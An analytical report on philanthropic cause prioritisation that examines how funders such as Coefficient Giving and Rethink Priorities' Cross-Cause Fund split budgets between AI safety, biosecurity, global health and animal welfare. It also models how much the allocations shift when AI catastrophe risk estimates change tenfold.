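Coefficient Giving tells critics who want a single scale that the worldviews have no common unit. This reply does not answer the objection, because the trade leaves the foundation with more safety and more health, so nobody has to decide how many lives a basis point of catastrophe risk is worth.

Letting each bucket save and borrow is a better answer. The safety staff could hold $10 million back until next year, and the health staff could spend $10 million of next year's money now, with the same result as the trade. Open Philanthropy's 2018 buckets can do much of this, because they hold capital rather than annual allowances and each has its own rule for saving. But the foundation also liked to keep each cause's budget stable from year to year so that specialist staff could plan. Stable budgets bring back part of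 Sempere's problem.

Saving doesn't help when the uncertainty is about the world rather than about timing. If the AI estimate rises tenfold and stays there, every future year looks better for safety work, so the safety staff have no years of weak opportunities in which to save. If the shares stay fixed, the foundation implicitly values a basis point of risk reduction at a tenth as many lives as before. Only an agreement made before the estimate changed, like the one in the table above, would let both sides gain.

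Sempere regards such trades as hacks because the negotiated exchange rate depends on arbitrary things such as how stubborn each side is. He suspects that funders would satisfy their own preferences better by deciding directly how much they value each kind of outcome, then moving money until an extra dollar would do equal good in every cause. An earlier forum post, *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas*, reached a similar conclusion and argued that Open Philanthropy should give nothing to causes it could see were much less effective.

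But direct valuation has arbitrary steps too, as the choice between 200 hens and 500 million shows. Sempere also concedes that the estimates his method needs don't yet exist. Existing estimates, he writes, are advanced for global health but nascent for animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative long-termist work. He would spend money to improve them, and thinks less than $10 million would be a small cost for a foundation with tens of billions. This spending seems right even for a foundation that keeps its buckets, because staff can't find a good trade without knowing roughly what each side would gain.

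### Comparing the last dollar in each bucket

Open Philanthropy's staff tried to estimate how much good additional money in each bucket would do. Cotra described the method to 80,000 Hours as the "last dollar" project. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation ever gives away will do the least good. The foundation should therefore make every grant now that would do more good per dollar than that last dollar, and save the rest.

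For near-termist grants, staff used cash transfers to very poor people as a clear minimum standard. These transfers could absorb all of the foundation's money at nearly constant returns, and a dollar does about 100 times as much good for the recipients as for an average American because they are about 100 times poorer. Berger told 80,000 Hours that GiveWell's top charities were about ten times better than cash transfers. After several years of searching, his team had found new causes roughly as good as those charities, but none that was both easy to scale up and ten times better.

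The long-termist side had no equivalent, so Cotra looked for one in biosecurity, where research is expensive and many people could do it. Her model assumed that large grants would bring forward, by several months to a year, the time when the world can respond to a new pathogen with a vaccine or drug within weeks. The benefit was avoiding a share of the biological extinction risk during the months saved. The cost came to about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, the cautious figure that later appeared in the online debate about prices.

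For people alive now, $200 trillion spread over 330 billion life-years is about $600 per life-year, six times Coefficient Giving's current health bar. But staff wanted to know whether the long-termist bucket could use all of the foundation's money without wasting it by long-termist standards, not whether biosecurity was more cost-effective than bednets. If extra money had been worthless even to long-termists, giving them more would have been hard to defend.

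Cotra's floor also suggests that the AI risk estimate might matter little within the long-termist bucket when money is plentiful. The floor is 0.05 basis points per $1 billion. At Lifland's rate, AI grants exceed it whether the risk is 10% or 1%, so the foundation should fund them all. They would fall below it only if the risk were under about 0.15%. The estimate starts to matter when there isn't enough money to fund every grant above the floor, because staff must then choose between AI and biosecurity projects that both exceed it.

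In 2021, there was more money available than good grants to spend it on. Berger said the long-termist team was significantly underspending its budget because it didn't know where to put the money, and Cotra said her side found substantially fewer opportunities than it wanted. A higher estimate of AI risk would have strengthened the case for building up the field, but a larger share of the budget would have had little immediate effect.

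Berger had other reasons for not putting everything into long-termism. He sympathized with the idea that most of what matters lies in the far future, but doubted that people could reason about it well enough to steer it. He also worried that long-termists get too little feedback to notice their mistakes. These doubts would still apply if the estimate of AI risk rose tenfold, because they concern what a grant can achieve.

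Staff also compared the animal and human buckets. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, a critique on the EA Forum, reported that animals had received an average of 17% of the foundation's near-termist money each year. Oehlsen, who led the global health and wellbeing grantmaking, replied in 2023 that animal and human work each had its own rough bar for funding. She estimated that the next dollar in each differed in cost-effectiveness by no more than a factor of 10, while the critic had claimed a factor of 1,000. She thought the smaller gap was within the margin of error. One reason for her estimate was that the best cage-free campaigns had already received funding, so the next animal grant was only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in an earlier analysis.

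Oehlsen said the foundation was unsure whether it should try to equalise returns between the two. If it became confident that it should and the gap was large, she expected it to change the allocation after giving staff plenty of notice.

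## How far allocations move when the estimate changes tenfold

If a foundation equalised returns across its causes, a new estimate of AI risk would move money between them. The amount would depend mainly on how quickly returns fall as a cause receives more money.

### Two causes with falling returns

Suppose a funder divides a budget between AI safety and global health. Each cause has a merit m, the good that a dollar does there at some fixed level of spending, and the good done by the next dollar is

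m × x^(−η)

where x is total spending on the cause and η measures how fast returns fall. (It is unrelated to the η in GiveWell's discount rate.) If η is 1, doubling the spending halves the good that the next dollar does. If η is 2, doubling cuts it to a quarter, and if η is 0.5, doubling cuts it by 29%. The formula gives an infinite return on the very first dollar, so it only makes sense for causes that already have some funding.

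The next dollar does equal good in both causes when

AI budget / health budget = (AI merit / health merit)^(1/η)

If AI safety and the other cause have equal merit at a 10% risk estimate, the funder splits the money evenly. If a grant removes a fixed share of the risk, AI safety's merit is proportional to the risk level, so cutting the estimate to 1% cuts its merit tenfold. With η = 1, the ratio of AI safety's budget to the other cause's becomes 1 to 10, and AI safety gets 9% of the money. With η = 2 the ratio is 1 to √10 and its share is 24%, and with η = 0.5 the ratio is 1 to 100 and its share is 1%.

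| How returns fall | AI's share if its merit halves | If it falls tenfold | If it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (constant returns) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| η = 0.5 | 20% | 1% | 99% |
| η = 0.7 | 27% | 4% | 96% |
| η = 1 | 33% | 9% | 91% |
| η = 2 | 41% | 24% | 76% |
| Fixed buckets | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money accomplishes about twice as much corresponds to η = 0.7, since total good grows as x^(1−η) and 10^0.3 is about 2. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives an example with logarithmic returns, which mean η = 1, and a hundredfold drop in cost-effectiveness after $100 million. At η = 1, a drop of that size takes a hundredfold rise in spending, say from $1 million to $100 million. Both values are illustrations, but after a tenfold cut in the risk estimate, a funder who used η = 0.7 would leave AI safety less than half as much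 money as one who used η = 1.

A tenfold change moves the most money when it takes a cause from somewhat better than the alternative to somewhat worse. The largest possible shift is 82 percentage points of the budget with η = 0.5, 52 points with η = 1 (from 76% to 24%), and 28 points with η = 2. A tenfold change moves much less money if one cause starts far ahead.

The costs given earlier show where real funders might fall in the table. For a funder who counts only people alive now, a healthy life-year costs $3 through AI safety at a 10% risk, $30 at 1% and $300 at 0.1%, compared with $50 through saving children's lives. The table assumes these costs apply when both causes have equal funding.

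| Risk level | AI's share, η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% | 94% | 80% |
| 1% | 74% | 63% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 14% | 29% |

Lowering the estimate from 10% to 1% moves 24 to 32 percentage points of this funder's budget. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% moves 27 to 71 points. A longtermist who rates AI safety 4,000 times as good as bednets would give AI safety 98% of the money even with η = 2, and a tenfold cut in the risk estimate would lower that share to 95%.

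A funder's ideal allocation is more sensitive to the risk estimate when other funders already support the same causes. Suppose others spend $100 million on each of two causes, and a new funder with $100 million splits it evenly because the merits are equal. If AI safety's merit halves and η is 1, its ideal total falls to $100 million out of $300 million. Other funders already supply that much, so the new funder should give AI safety nothing. A small donor in a large field should therefore allocate money almost as if returns were constant.

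Returns can also fall at different speeds in different causes. If cash transfers have constant returns at any scale and η is 1 for AI safety, a tenfold cut in AI's merit reduces its budget to a tenth, from 50% of the total to 5%. A tenfold rise moves the whole budget to AI safety, because the value of an additional dollar in cash transfers doesn't rise as their budget shrinks.

### Rethink Priorities' model, step by step

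The model behind Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched on 20 May 2026, applies similar reasoning to eight real charitable funds. Rethink Priorities lists two that work on global health and lead poisoning, three on animal welfare, and one each on nuclear weapons, AI (Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund) and pandemics (Sentinel Bio).

The researchers begin by simulating each fund's effects many times, in units suited to its work, such as years of life saved or years of chicken suffering avoided. They divide the effects among six periods, from the next five years to everything more than 500 years away. The score for one effect is

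score = moral weight × sum over periods of (value in the period × discount factor for the period)

and a fund's score is the total over its effects. Rethink Priorities works through an example with a human life-year weighted at 1 and discount factors that fall from 1 for the first five years to 0.10 after 500. GiveWell's effect on lives saved is worth 11,706 in the first period, 910 in the second, 325 in the third, 65 in the fourth and nothing later, which gives about 12,900. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring GiveWell to 20,024. Funds that reduce extinction risk have values around 10³² in the last period alone, so even the factor of 0.10 leaves scores around 10³¹.

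The model then allocates the budget in small steps, each to the fund with the highest marginal score, and lowers that score as the fund fills up. The example's worldview gives weight to the far future, ignores animals and has no aversion to risk. Under this worldview, a $10 million budget goes entirely to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million, biosecurity gets $60 million and nuclear risk gets $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing, because its first dollar scores about a tenth as much as biosecurity's. Biosecurity still gets the tenth and last step after receiving $50 million, so its marginal score must have fallen less than about tenfold by then.

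The same fund scores differently under different worldviews. At launch the model used 14 worldviews, each with a credence. Duffy, who also worked on this model, said in the discussion with Rethink Priorities that five of the 14, with a combined 30% of the credence, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away.

The far-future scores assume a time of perils, in which risk is high now but later falls to a low level. Duffy explained that the researchers chose this assumption because it made sums over the distant future manageable and because many people who work on catastrophic risk believe it. She called it a weakness, since risk might stay flat or rise and fall several times. The assumption makes the AI score roughly proportional to the estimated risk, which would cancel out if risk were the same in every century.

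In 2023, Rethink Priorities built a forerunner, the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which compared individual projects instead of dividing a budget. Users entered a range for each uncertain quantity, including the yearly chance of extinction in different future eras, and the program drew random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of results per $1,000. The model let a safety project lower or raise risk for a few decades but not permanently. By default, it counted effects only over the first thousand years.

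When users counted further into the future, how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads to other star systems mattered far more than the other quantities. The average value of safety work could switch between positive and negative from one run to the next. The 2023 model also drew every quantity independently, which its builders thought could matter a great deal. If projects were more likely to backfire in the same futures where people settle space quickly, that average might be massively negative. For a user with a long time horizon, a tenfold change in the AI risk estimate would therefore have been hard to detect among larger uncertainties.

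### Splitting by credence or averaging the scores

Once each worldview has its own scores, a donor has to decide how to combine them. Rethink Priorities illustrates how much this choice matters with a donor who has $10 million, 20% credence in the longtermist worldview from the earlier example, and 80% credence in a version of it that distrusts the most optimistic simulations.

One aggregation method divides the money among worldviews in proportion to their credences. The longtermist share, $2 million, goes to biosecurity, and the sceptical share, $8 million, goes to GiveWell. The other method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives all $10 million to the fund with the highest average, which is biosecurity.

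The published scores show why. Biosecurity scores 1.12 × 10³¹ under the longtermist view and −5.18 × 10²⁹ under the sceptical one, so its average is

0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰

GiveWell's average is about 19,800. The sceptical view has four-fifths of the credence but does not change the allocation. Biosecurity would keep all the money until credence in the longtermist view fell below about 4%, when biosecurity's average would turn negative.

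Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a view with a small credence can dictate the result if the stakes are large enough on that view. Some people accept it. In *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the research series behind the 2023 model, Jack Malde (JKM, 2023) gives the highest credence to maximising expected value and averages scores in this way. He says that work on existential risk therefore only has to be hugely valuable on that one theory to swamp his other giving. But he also took from the series that the work may be hugely valuable only in a few unlikely scenarios.

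Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods, which treat worldviews like delegates in a parliament negotiating over the budget. *Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* sets out the parliamentary idea formally. In one such method, Nash bargaining, the chosen split is the one that maximises the product of each worldview's gains, with each gain raised to the power of the worldview's credence. Suppose the longtermist view values only biosecurity, the sceptical view values only GiveWell, returns are constant, and failing to agree would leave both with nothing. If biosecurity receives x million dollars out of 10, the quantity to maximise is

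x^0.2 × (10 − x)^0.8

which is largest at x = 2. Multiplying every longtermist score by ten multiplies the whole expression by 10^0.2 at every value of x, so the best split is still $2 million. Under Nash bargaining, raising the stakes doesn't win a worldview more money. The scores matter only when a worldview values several funds and its ranking of them changes.

The method chosen for handling moral uncertainty can determine whether a tenfold change in the AI estimate moves all of the allocation, part of it or none. Rethink Priorities' essay *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* argues that these methods disagree profoundly even when the beliefs and facts are the same, and that the choice among them may matter more than the choice of ethical theory. The Cross-Cause Fund's model runs several methods and averages their allocations, weighting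 each by the credence assigned to the method. If maximising expected choiceworthiness had a 20% credence and switched its whole allocation from biosecurity to AI, while the other methods' allocations stayed the same, the final split would shift by 20 percentage points.

### Multiplying the AI score by ten

Rethink Priorities hasn't published how its split would change if the estimated risk of AI catastrophe changed tenfold, so the calculation here is this report's own. It multiplies or divides the AI fund's published risk-neutral score of 1.10 × 10³⁰ by ten and leaves the other scores unchanged, which is correct if the fund removes a fixed share of the risk.

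| AI estimate | AI fund's score | Compared with biosecurity (1.12 × 10³¹) | Compared with GiveWell (20,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut tenfold | 1.10 × 10²⁹ | 1% as high | 5.5 × 10²⁴ times as high |
| As published | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | 10% as high | 5.5 × 10²⁵ times as high |
| Raised tenfold | 1.10 × 10³¹ | 98% as high | 5.5 × 10²⁶ times as high |

In the $10 million example, the longtermist donor gives everything to biosecurity in all three rows, so varying the AI estimate over a hundredfold range doesn't change the allocation. With $100 million, cutting the estimate changes nothing because the AI fund wasn't getting any money. Raising it brings the AI fund almost level with the other two catastrophic-risk funds, so it would probably get some of the $100 million that otherwise goes to them. GiveWell gets nothing in any of these cases.

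This result changes if the model includes the effect of AI risk on the other two funds. A rise in AI risk from 1% to 10% makes the future that biosecurity and nuclear work protect less likely, which lowers both funds' scores by 9%, to about 1.02 × 10³¹ and 1.01 × 10³¹. The AI fund then scores highest, at 1.10 × 10³¹, and receives the whole $10 million.

Adding other worldviews limits how much money can move. In a larger example from Rethink Priorities, a donor with $100 million has 45% credence in the longtermist view, 40% in a view that values animals, and 15% in a sceptical view focused on people. Splitting the money by credence gives $40 million to animal welfare, $27 million to biosecurity, $18 million to nuclear risk and $15 million to GiveWell. Raising the AI estimate tenfold could redirect some of the $45 million allocated under the longtermist view. The other $55 million wouldn't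 move, because both of the other views use the sceptical setting, which gives the AI fund a negative score.

For the donor with 20% credence in the longtermist view and 80% in the sceptical one, the AI fund's average score is about −2.1 × 10³¹, because the sceptical score is negative and much larger in size than the longtermist one. Multiplying both scores by ten makes the average ten times more negative, so, oddly, the fund falls further behind when the donor becomes more worried about AI. That would make sense if the fund were likely to do harm, but here the result depends on a choice about which simulations to disregard.

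A tenfold change matters more under worldviews that ignore the distant future, because the scores are much closer together. The launch version included five such worldviews, which together had 30% of the credence. Suppose, generously, that all five resembled the funder above who counts only people alive now, with η = 1 and a separate budget. Raising the risk from 1% to 10% would raise AI's share of that 30% from 63% to 94%, adding about 10 points of the whole budget. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% would cut AI's share of the whole budget by about 14 points. These worldviews also differ over animals and risk, so the shifts would probably be smaller.

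### Where users could enter their own estimate

According to Rethink Priorities, if a worldview put the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe at X%, the model at launch applied an X% discount to every fund outside AI. Raising that chance from 1% to 10% therefore cut the other funds from 99% to 90% of their value, a loss of about 9%. The AI fund's own score should have risen about tenfold, but it didn't change, because the estimates for each fund are the same under every worldview.

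Users of the Donor Compass, a public quiz that runs a version of the model, faced the same problem. The quiz asked how much priority to give to reducing existential risk from AI, with a slider from 0% (no adjustment) to 100% (only AI work counts). A commenter on Rethink Priorities' launch post said the question baffled them and a colleague because they couldn't tell what 20% or 50% meant. A user who thinks AI safety is ten times as valuable as the model assumes would have to set the slider to 90%, which divides the value of everything else by ten, but someone who reads the question as asking for the chance of catastrophe might enter 10%.

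For the same reason, the one published test, which raised the discount from 40% to 90%, is close to a test of the AI estimate. The higher discount made AI work six times as valuable relative to the other funds but shifted allocations only slightly, so a donor with the same worldviews should expect a similarly small shift from a sixfold rise in the estimated risk.

### The published split and the changes since May

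Rethink Priorities last revised the launch split for its Cross-Cause Fund on 18 May 2026, assuming a budget of $200 million. By commenters' figures, the split gave 46% to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and left 54% for global health and catastrophic risks together. Rethink Priorities says on the fund's home page that it is less confident in the division among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the other divisions, because the shares of risk behind it are so uncertain.

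Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first distribution allocated more than $700,000 in line with the recommended split. That is about 0.35% of the $200 million budget the model assumes, and less than one of its $2 million steps. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of a much larger donor's portfolio, which is reasonable if other donors follow the same advice. If the model were run on $700,000 alone, returns would barely diminish, so each worldview's whole share would go to its top-ranked fund. A change in the AI estimate would then affect the allocation only if it changed a worldview's top-ranked fund.

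The description of the model that Rethink Priorities had on its website in mid-November differs from the May version in several ways.

| Part of the model | May 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
| AI's effect on other funds | One discount | A multiplier for each fund, with extinction handled separately |
| Doubt about distant effects | One discount factor per period | Separate factors for effects that fade and for effects nobody can predict |
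| Distrust of extreme simulations | Part of the attitude to risk | A setting of its own |
| Chance that an animal matters at all | Part of its moral weight | A separate probability |

The change to how distant effects are treated affects AI most directly. A worldview now has two factors for each period. The "wash-out" factor accounts for the possibility that effects fade or that the future is smaller than assumed, and the "cluelessness" factor for the possibility that guesses about whether the effects are good or bad are arbitrary. A funder who doubts the time of perils can set a low wash-out factor for the last period, but this has almost no effect unless the factor is zero. On the March scores, the AI fund would beat GiveWell with any factor above about 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

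Clara, a commenter on the launch, had asked in May whether the model was very sensitive to using zero rather than any other number for the years after 500. Duffy agreed that it could be, and said that using 14 worldviews, some with a zero there, softened the effect. So the credence given to the worldviews with a zero limits how much the far future can dominate, and therefore how much the AI estimate can matter when the method splits money by credence.

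In May, Rethink Priorities promised that it would soon publish a detailed sensitivity analysis showing how the split responds to changes in each input. It was still preparing the analysis in mid-November. Until the analysis appears, donors have one informal test, the 90% discount, and the organisation's judgement that beliefs about animals, risk and the predictability of the far future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness.

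### Criticisms of the model

The longest public argument about the fund concerned the people who built it. Nick Laing, a forum user, commented on Rethink Priorities' launch post that half of the research team had advocated animal welfare work and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He later added that the project involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis replied that the people Laing had counted weren't the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that critics could inspect every assumption and say which one was wrong.

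Davis is right that a specific mistake is better evidence of bias than a list of past jobs. When Vasco Grilo, another forum user, asked about an estimate in the fund's documents, staff discovered that they had mistyped the upper end of the range for chickens helped per dollar as 22 instead of 29. They corrected it, according to the discussion of the first distribution by Rethink Priorities. But checking inputs can't settle Laing's point, because no other group has built a comparable model, though Davis said he wished one would. A donor who distrusts this split therefore has only their own judgement to compare it with.

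Grilo mainly criticizes the choices the quiz offers. Its lowest setting above zero counts a shrimp at 0.1% of a human, while he thinks a reasonable person might say a millionth, in proportion to neuron count. He also objects that the model counts effects on people more than 500 years away but leaves out the effects of farm reforms on soil insects, which may be larger than the effects on the hens. Duffy answered that researchers already have frameworks for valuing reductions in extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows even whether the effect on soil animals is good. Her distinction is fair for extinction but weaker for an AI grant, which might raise the risk instead of lowering it.

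Another commenter, Benton, gave consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, far less than the 60% credence used in the model, and pointed out that the model left out his preferred theory. Rethink Priorities concedes that its versions of other moral theories are rough stand-ins, because the model must reduce every option to one number. This matters for the effect of AI risk mainly because it changes the share of money allocated under each kind of theory.

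### Averaging rival estimates

The examples so far change the estimate tenfold at a stroke. A funder who takes several estimates seriously will rarely do that. With equal credence in a 1% risk and a 10% risk, the funder's risk level is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

If the funder becomes certain that 10% is right, its risk estimate rises from 5.5% by a factor of only 1.8, whereas certainty that 1% is right lowers it by a factor of 5.5. Ordinary evidence changes the estimate less. The table assumes that the funder splits money evenly between AI safety and health at a 5.5% risk, and that η is 1.

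| What the funder learns | Credence in 10% | Risk level | AI's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% | 5.5% | 50% |
| Evidence ten times likelier if 1% is right | 9% | 1.8% | 25% |
| That 1% is certainly right | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| Evidence ten times likelier if 10% is right | 91% | 9.2% | 63% |
| That 10% is certainly right | 100% | 10% | 65% |

Because the higher estimate supplies most of the average, alarming news moves the budget much less than reassuring news does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, a more extreme case, the concerned participants' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% average to about 10%. If the sceptics raised their figure tenfold, the average would rise only to 10.6%, but if the concerned group cut theirs tenfold, it would fall to 1.1%. If neither group changes its mind, a funder who starts with equal credence in both has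 to lower their credence in the concerned group to below 5% to reach a 1% risk. How far the funder trusts the concerned group therefore matters more than refining the sceptics' estimate.

A funder unsure of the risk should work out a grant's value under each estimate and average those values. Averaging the risk first is reliable only when the grant's value is proportional to the risk. In the earlier log-odds model, $1 billion removes 10 basis points of risk if the risk is 10% or 90%, but 28 if it is 50%. A funder who gives equal weight to 10% and 90% should therefore expect the grant to remove 10 basis points, not the 28 implied by the average risk of 50%.

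A funder could instead treat each estimate as a worldview and give it a share of the money in proportion to its credence. This applies a rule made for moral questions to a factual one, and it changes the result. Suppose the funder has 20% credence in a 10% risk and 80% in a 1% risk, with the same assumptions as in the table. Averaging gives a risk of 2.8%, and AI safety gets 34% of the budget. If the budget is split by credence, the 20% assigned to the higher estimate all goes to AI safety. That is already more than the 15% that AI safety would get if the risk were 1%, so the other 80% goes to other causes and AI safety gets 20% in total.

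Splitting the money can also hide changes of opinion. If the higher estimate fell from 10% to 6%, the average would fall to 2% and AI's share to 27%. Under the split, AI's share would stay at 20%, because someone who believes the risk is 6% still thinks AI safety has too little money. A funder can avoid both problems by averaging the factual estimates before dividing money among moral views. Rethink Priorities mostly works in that order, since it makes one set of estimates for each fund and applies every worldview to it.

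## What large funders have said and done

Few funders publish the risk estimates behind their AI grants. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, did so in September 2022 and said which changes in its estimates would alter its giving. It offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, listed three probabilities and the levels a submission would have to move them to.

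| Claim | Probability in 2022 | $500,000 for moving it down to | $500,000 for moving it up to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize | No prize |

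These were Beckstead's own betting odds, which he said didn't necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team. For the 15%, he relied on an analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose final estimate he thought was perhaps a little low. He combined several rough models to get the odds on AGI.

If the 15% also holds for AGI that arrives after 2070, the overall risk by 2100 is 0.6 × 15% = 9%. Replacing the 15% with 7% gives 4.2%, and replacing it with 35% gives 21%. So the fund expected a little more than a twofold change to matter a great deal. Beckstead wrote that learning it was wrong about AI "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

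That is about what the two-cause model with η = 1 implies. A funder that splits its money evenly between AI safety and another cause when it estimates the risk at 15% would give AI safety 32% if its estimate were 7%, and 70% if it were 35%. The far-future comparison with bednets doesn't imply such a shift, because a twofold change in the risk is small next to a 4,000-fold gap. The fund's stated mission was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, so the money would presumably have moved between AI and other ways of doing that, such as biosecurity.

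Beckstead offered the big prizes only for large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. But none of the three claims concerns how much a grant reduces the risk. If a grant shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount, it removes 1.8 times as much risk when catastrophe is 35% likely as when it is 15% likely, but only 1.5 times as much when it is 75% likely. Discovering that catastrophe was 75% likely, which would have won $1.5 million, should then have raised AI spending by less than discovering that it was 35% likely, which would have won $500,000.

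FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline, so nobody found out how the Future Fund would have reacted. Its team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid. In *Question just to double-check*, a forum thread on what would happen to the entries, one user wanted another funder to take over, arguing that the leading grantmakers needed persuading that the risk given AGI was well above 35%. Another replied that the collapse had left other projects of equal or greater merit without funding.

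### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced a successor contest on 21 November 2022 (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Its prizes were much smaller, totaling $225,000 across six winners. Entrants had to address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI developed by 2070. An anonymous panel of staff from the global health and longtermist teams judged the entries, giving two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one-third to whether it clarified the concepts.

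Open Philanthropy (2023) published the panel's starting beliefs. The panelists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%, and their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Colleagues therefore already disagreed about the risk by a factor of ten, a difference that might change a budget. The ends of the range for AGI by 2043 are also the same as the Future Fund's thresholds, so people at one foundation held views that another funder had said would significantly alter its thinking.

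Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. Four of the six winners have titles that state a reassuring conclusion (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence for a sudden jump in which AI capabilities outrun alignment. David Wheaton estimated the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, at under 1% by default. Michael Cohen argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe. In the other two winning entries, Zach Freitas-Groff wrote about estimating the risk from historical comparisons, and Alex Bates wrote about handling uncertainty in the inputs to risk estimates.

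Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which the funder called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". A panelist at the bottom of the staff range put the risk at 5% if AGI is developed. Assuming a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, that implies a 2.5% risk, well above the median superforecaster's 0.38%, though the panelist's figure includes catastrophes short of extinction.

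Schukraft's announcement includes no revised probabilities. He cautioned that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The contest is therefore evidence that the foundation wanted to hear arguments that it was wrong about the risk, but not that it was persuaded. Its AI spending rose steeply over the following three years.

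### Coefficient Giving from 2024 to 2026

The AI and biosecurity figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The GiveWell figures for 2024 and 2025 are a yearly average of the $300 million that the foundation committed in October 2023 for three years.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
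| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $175 million, raised in July to $1 billion |

The other rows make it less likely that the foundation had become far more worried about AI than the top row alone might suggest. AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. If biosecurity grants continue at the same monthly pace, the ratio for 2026 will be above four. If AI's merit had risen tenfold while biosecurity's stayed the same, the ratio would have risen tenfold with η = 1 and tripled with η = 2.

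The foundation's funding for AI, biosecurity and GiveWell grew at least fivefold each in two years, and it says its farm animal work is also growing significantly. A larger total budget would increase funding across all these areas. A higher estimate of AI catastrophe risk could explain some of the growth in biosecurity, since AI can make pandemics more likely, but it would not raise the GiveWell allocation.

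Coefficient Giving increased its grants for technical safety research, one part of its AI total, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger attributes the increase to tractability. He explains that more capable models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, so the field was now short of money and talent rather than promising research directions. The team then published a detailed call for proposals, simplified its approvals and made over 200 grants.

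Berger also said he had initially doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow, but it didn't, and he came to see fast progress as the default. He noted that such extrapolation can also feed a bubble. But he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might do better to spend the year creating organisations that could absorb more money in future. Six months later, the foundation committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

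The September post gives two reasons for the acceleration. Many experts, and the head of the programme, now expect transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years. The foundation also expects a wave of new philanthropic money, which the field can use well only if organisations start growing now. Staff time, rather than a shortage of good projects, limits further growth.

None of these posts gives a probability of AI catastrophe or lists a higher one among its reasons. But shorter timelines can raise the near-term risk even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous AI is. Suppose a funder thinks transformative AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and raises the chance that it arrives within five years from 10% to 40% and the chance that it arrives by 2100 from 80% to 90%. The five-year risk goes from 1% to 4%, while the risk by 2100 goes only from 8% to 9%. This funder has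 good reason to spend sooner but little reason to spend more in total. The foundation's account is close to that, since the head of the programme thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.

### The GiveWell allocation

The July increase from $175 million to $1 billion is the largest shift in the health budget. Coefficient Giving's main reason was that it expected new money, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz that supplies most of its funds. Its second reason was that transformative AI could make the world richer, which would reduce the need for aid. Its third was Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster.

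GiveWell got so much of the extra money partly because it can spend large sums with little work by Coefficient Giving's staff, and partly because the two organisations' funding bars did not match. When Coefficient Giving lowered its bar from 2,000x to 1,000x, or $100 per healthy life-year, it estimated that the new bar was about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's bar was 6 times that benchmark, so it was turning down grants that Coefficient Giving would have wanted to fund.

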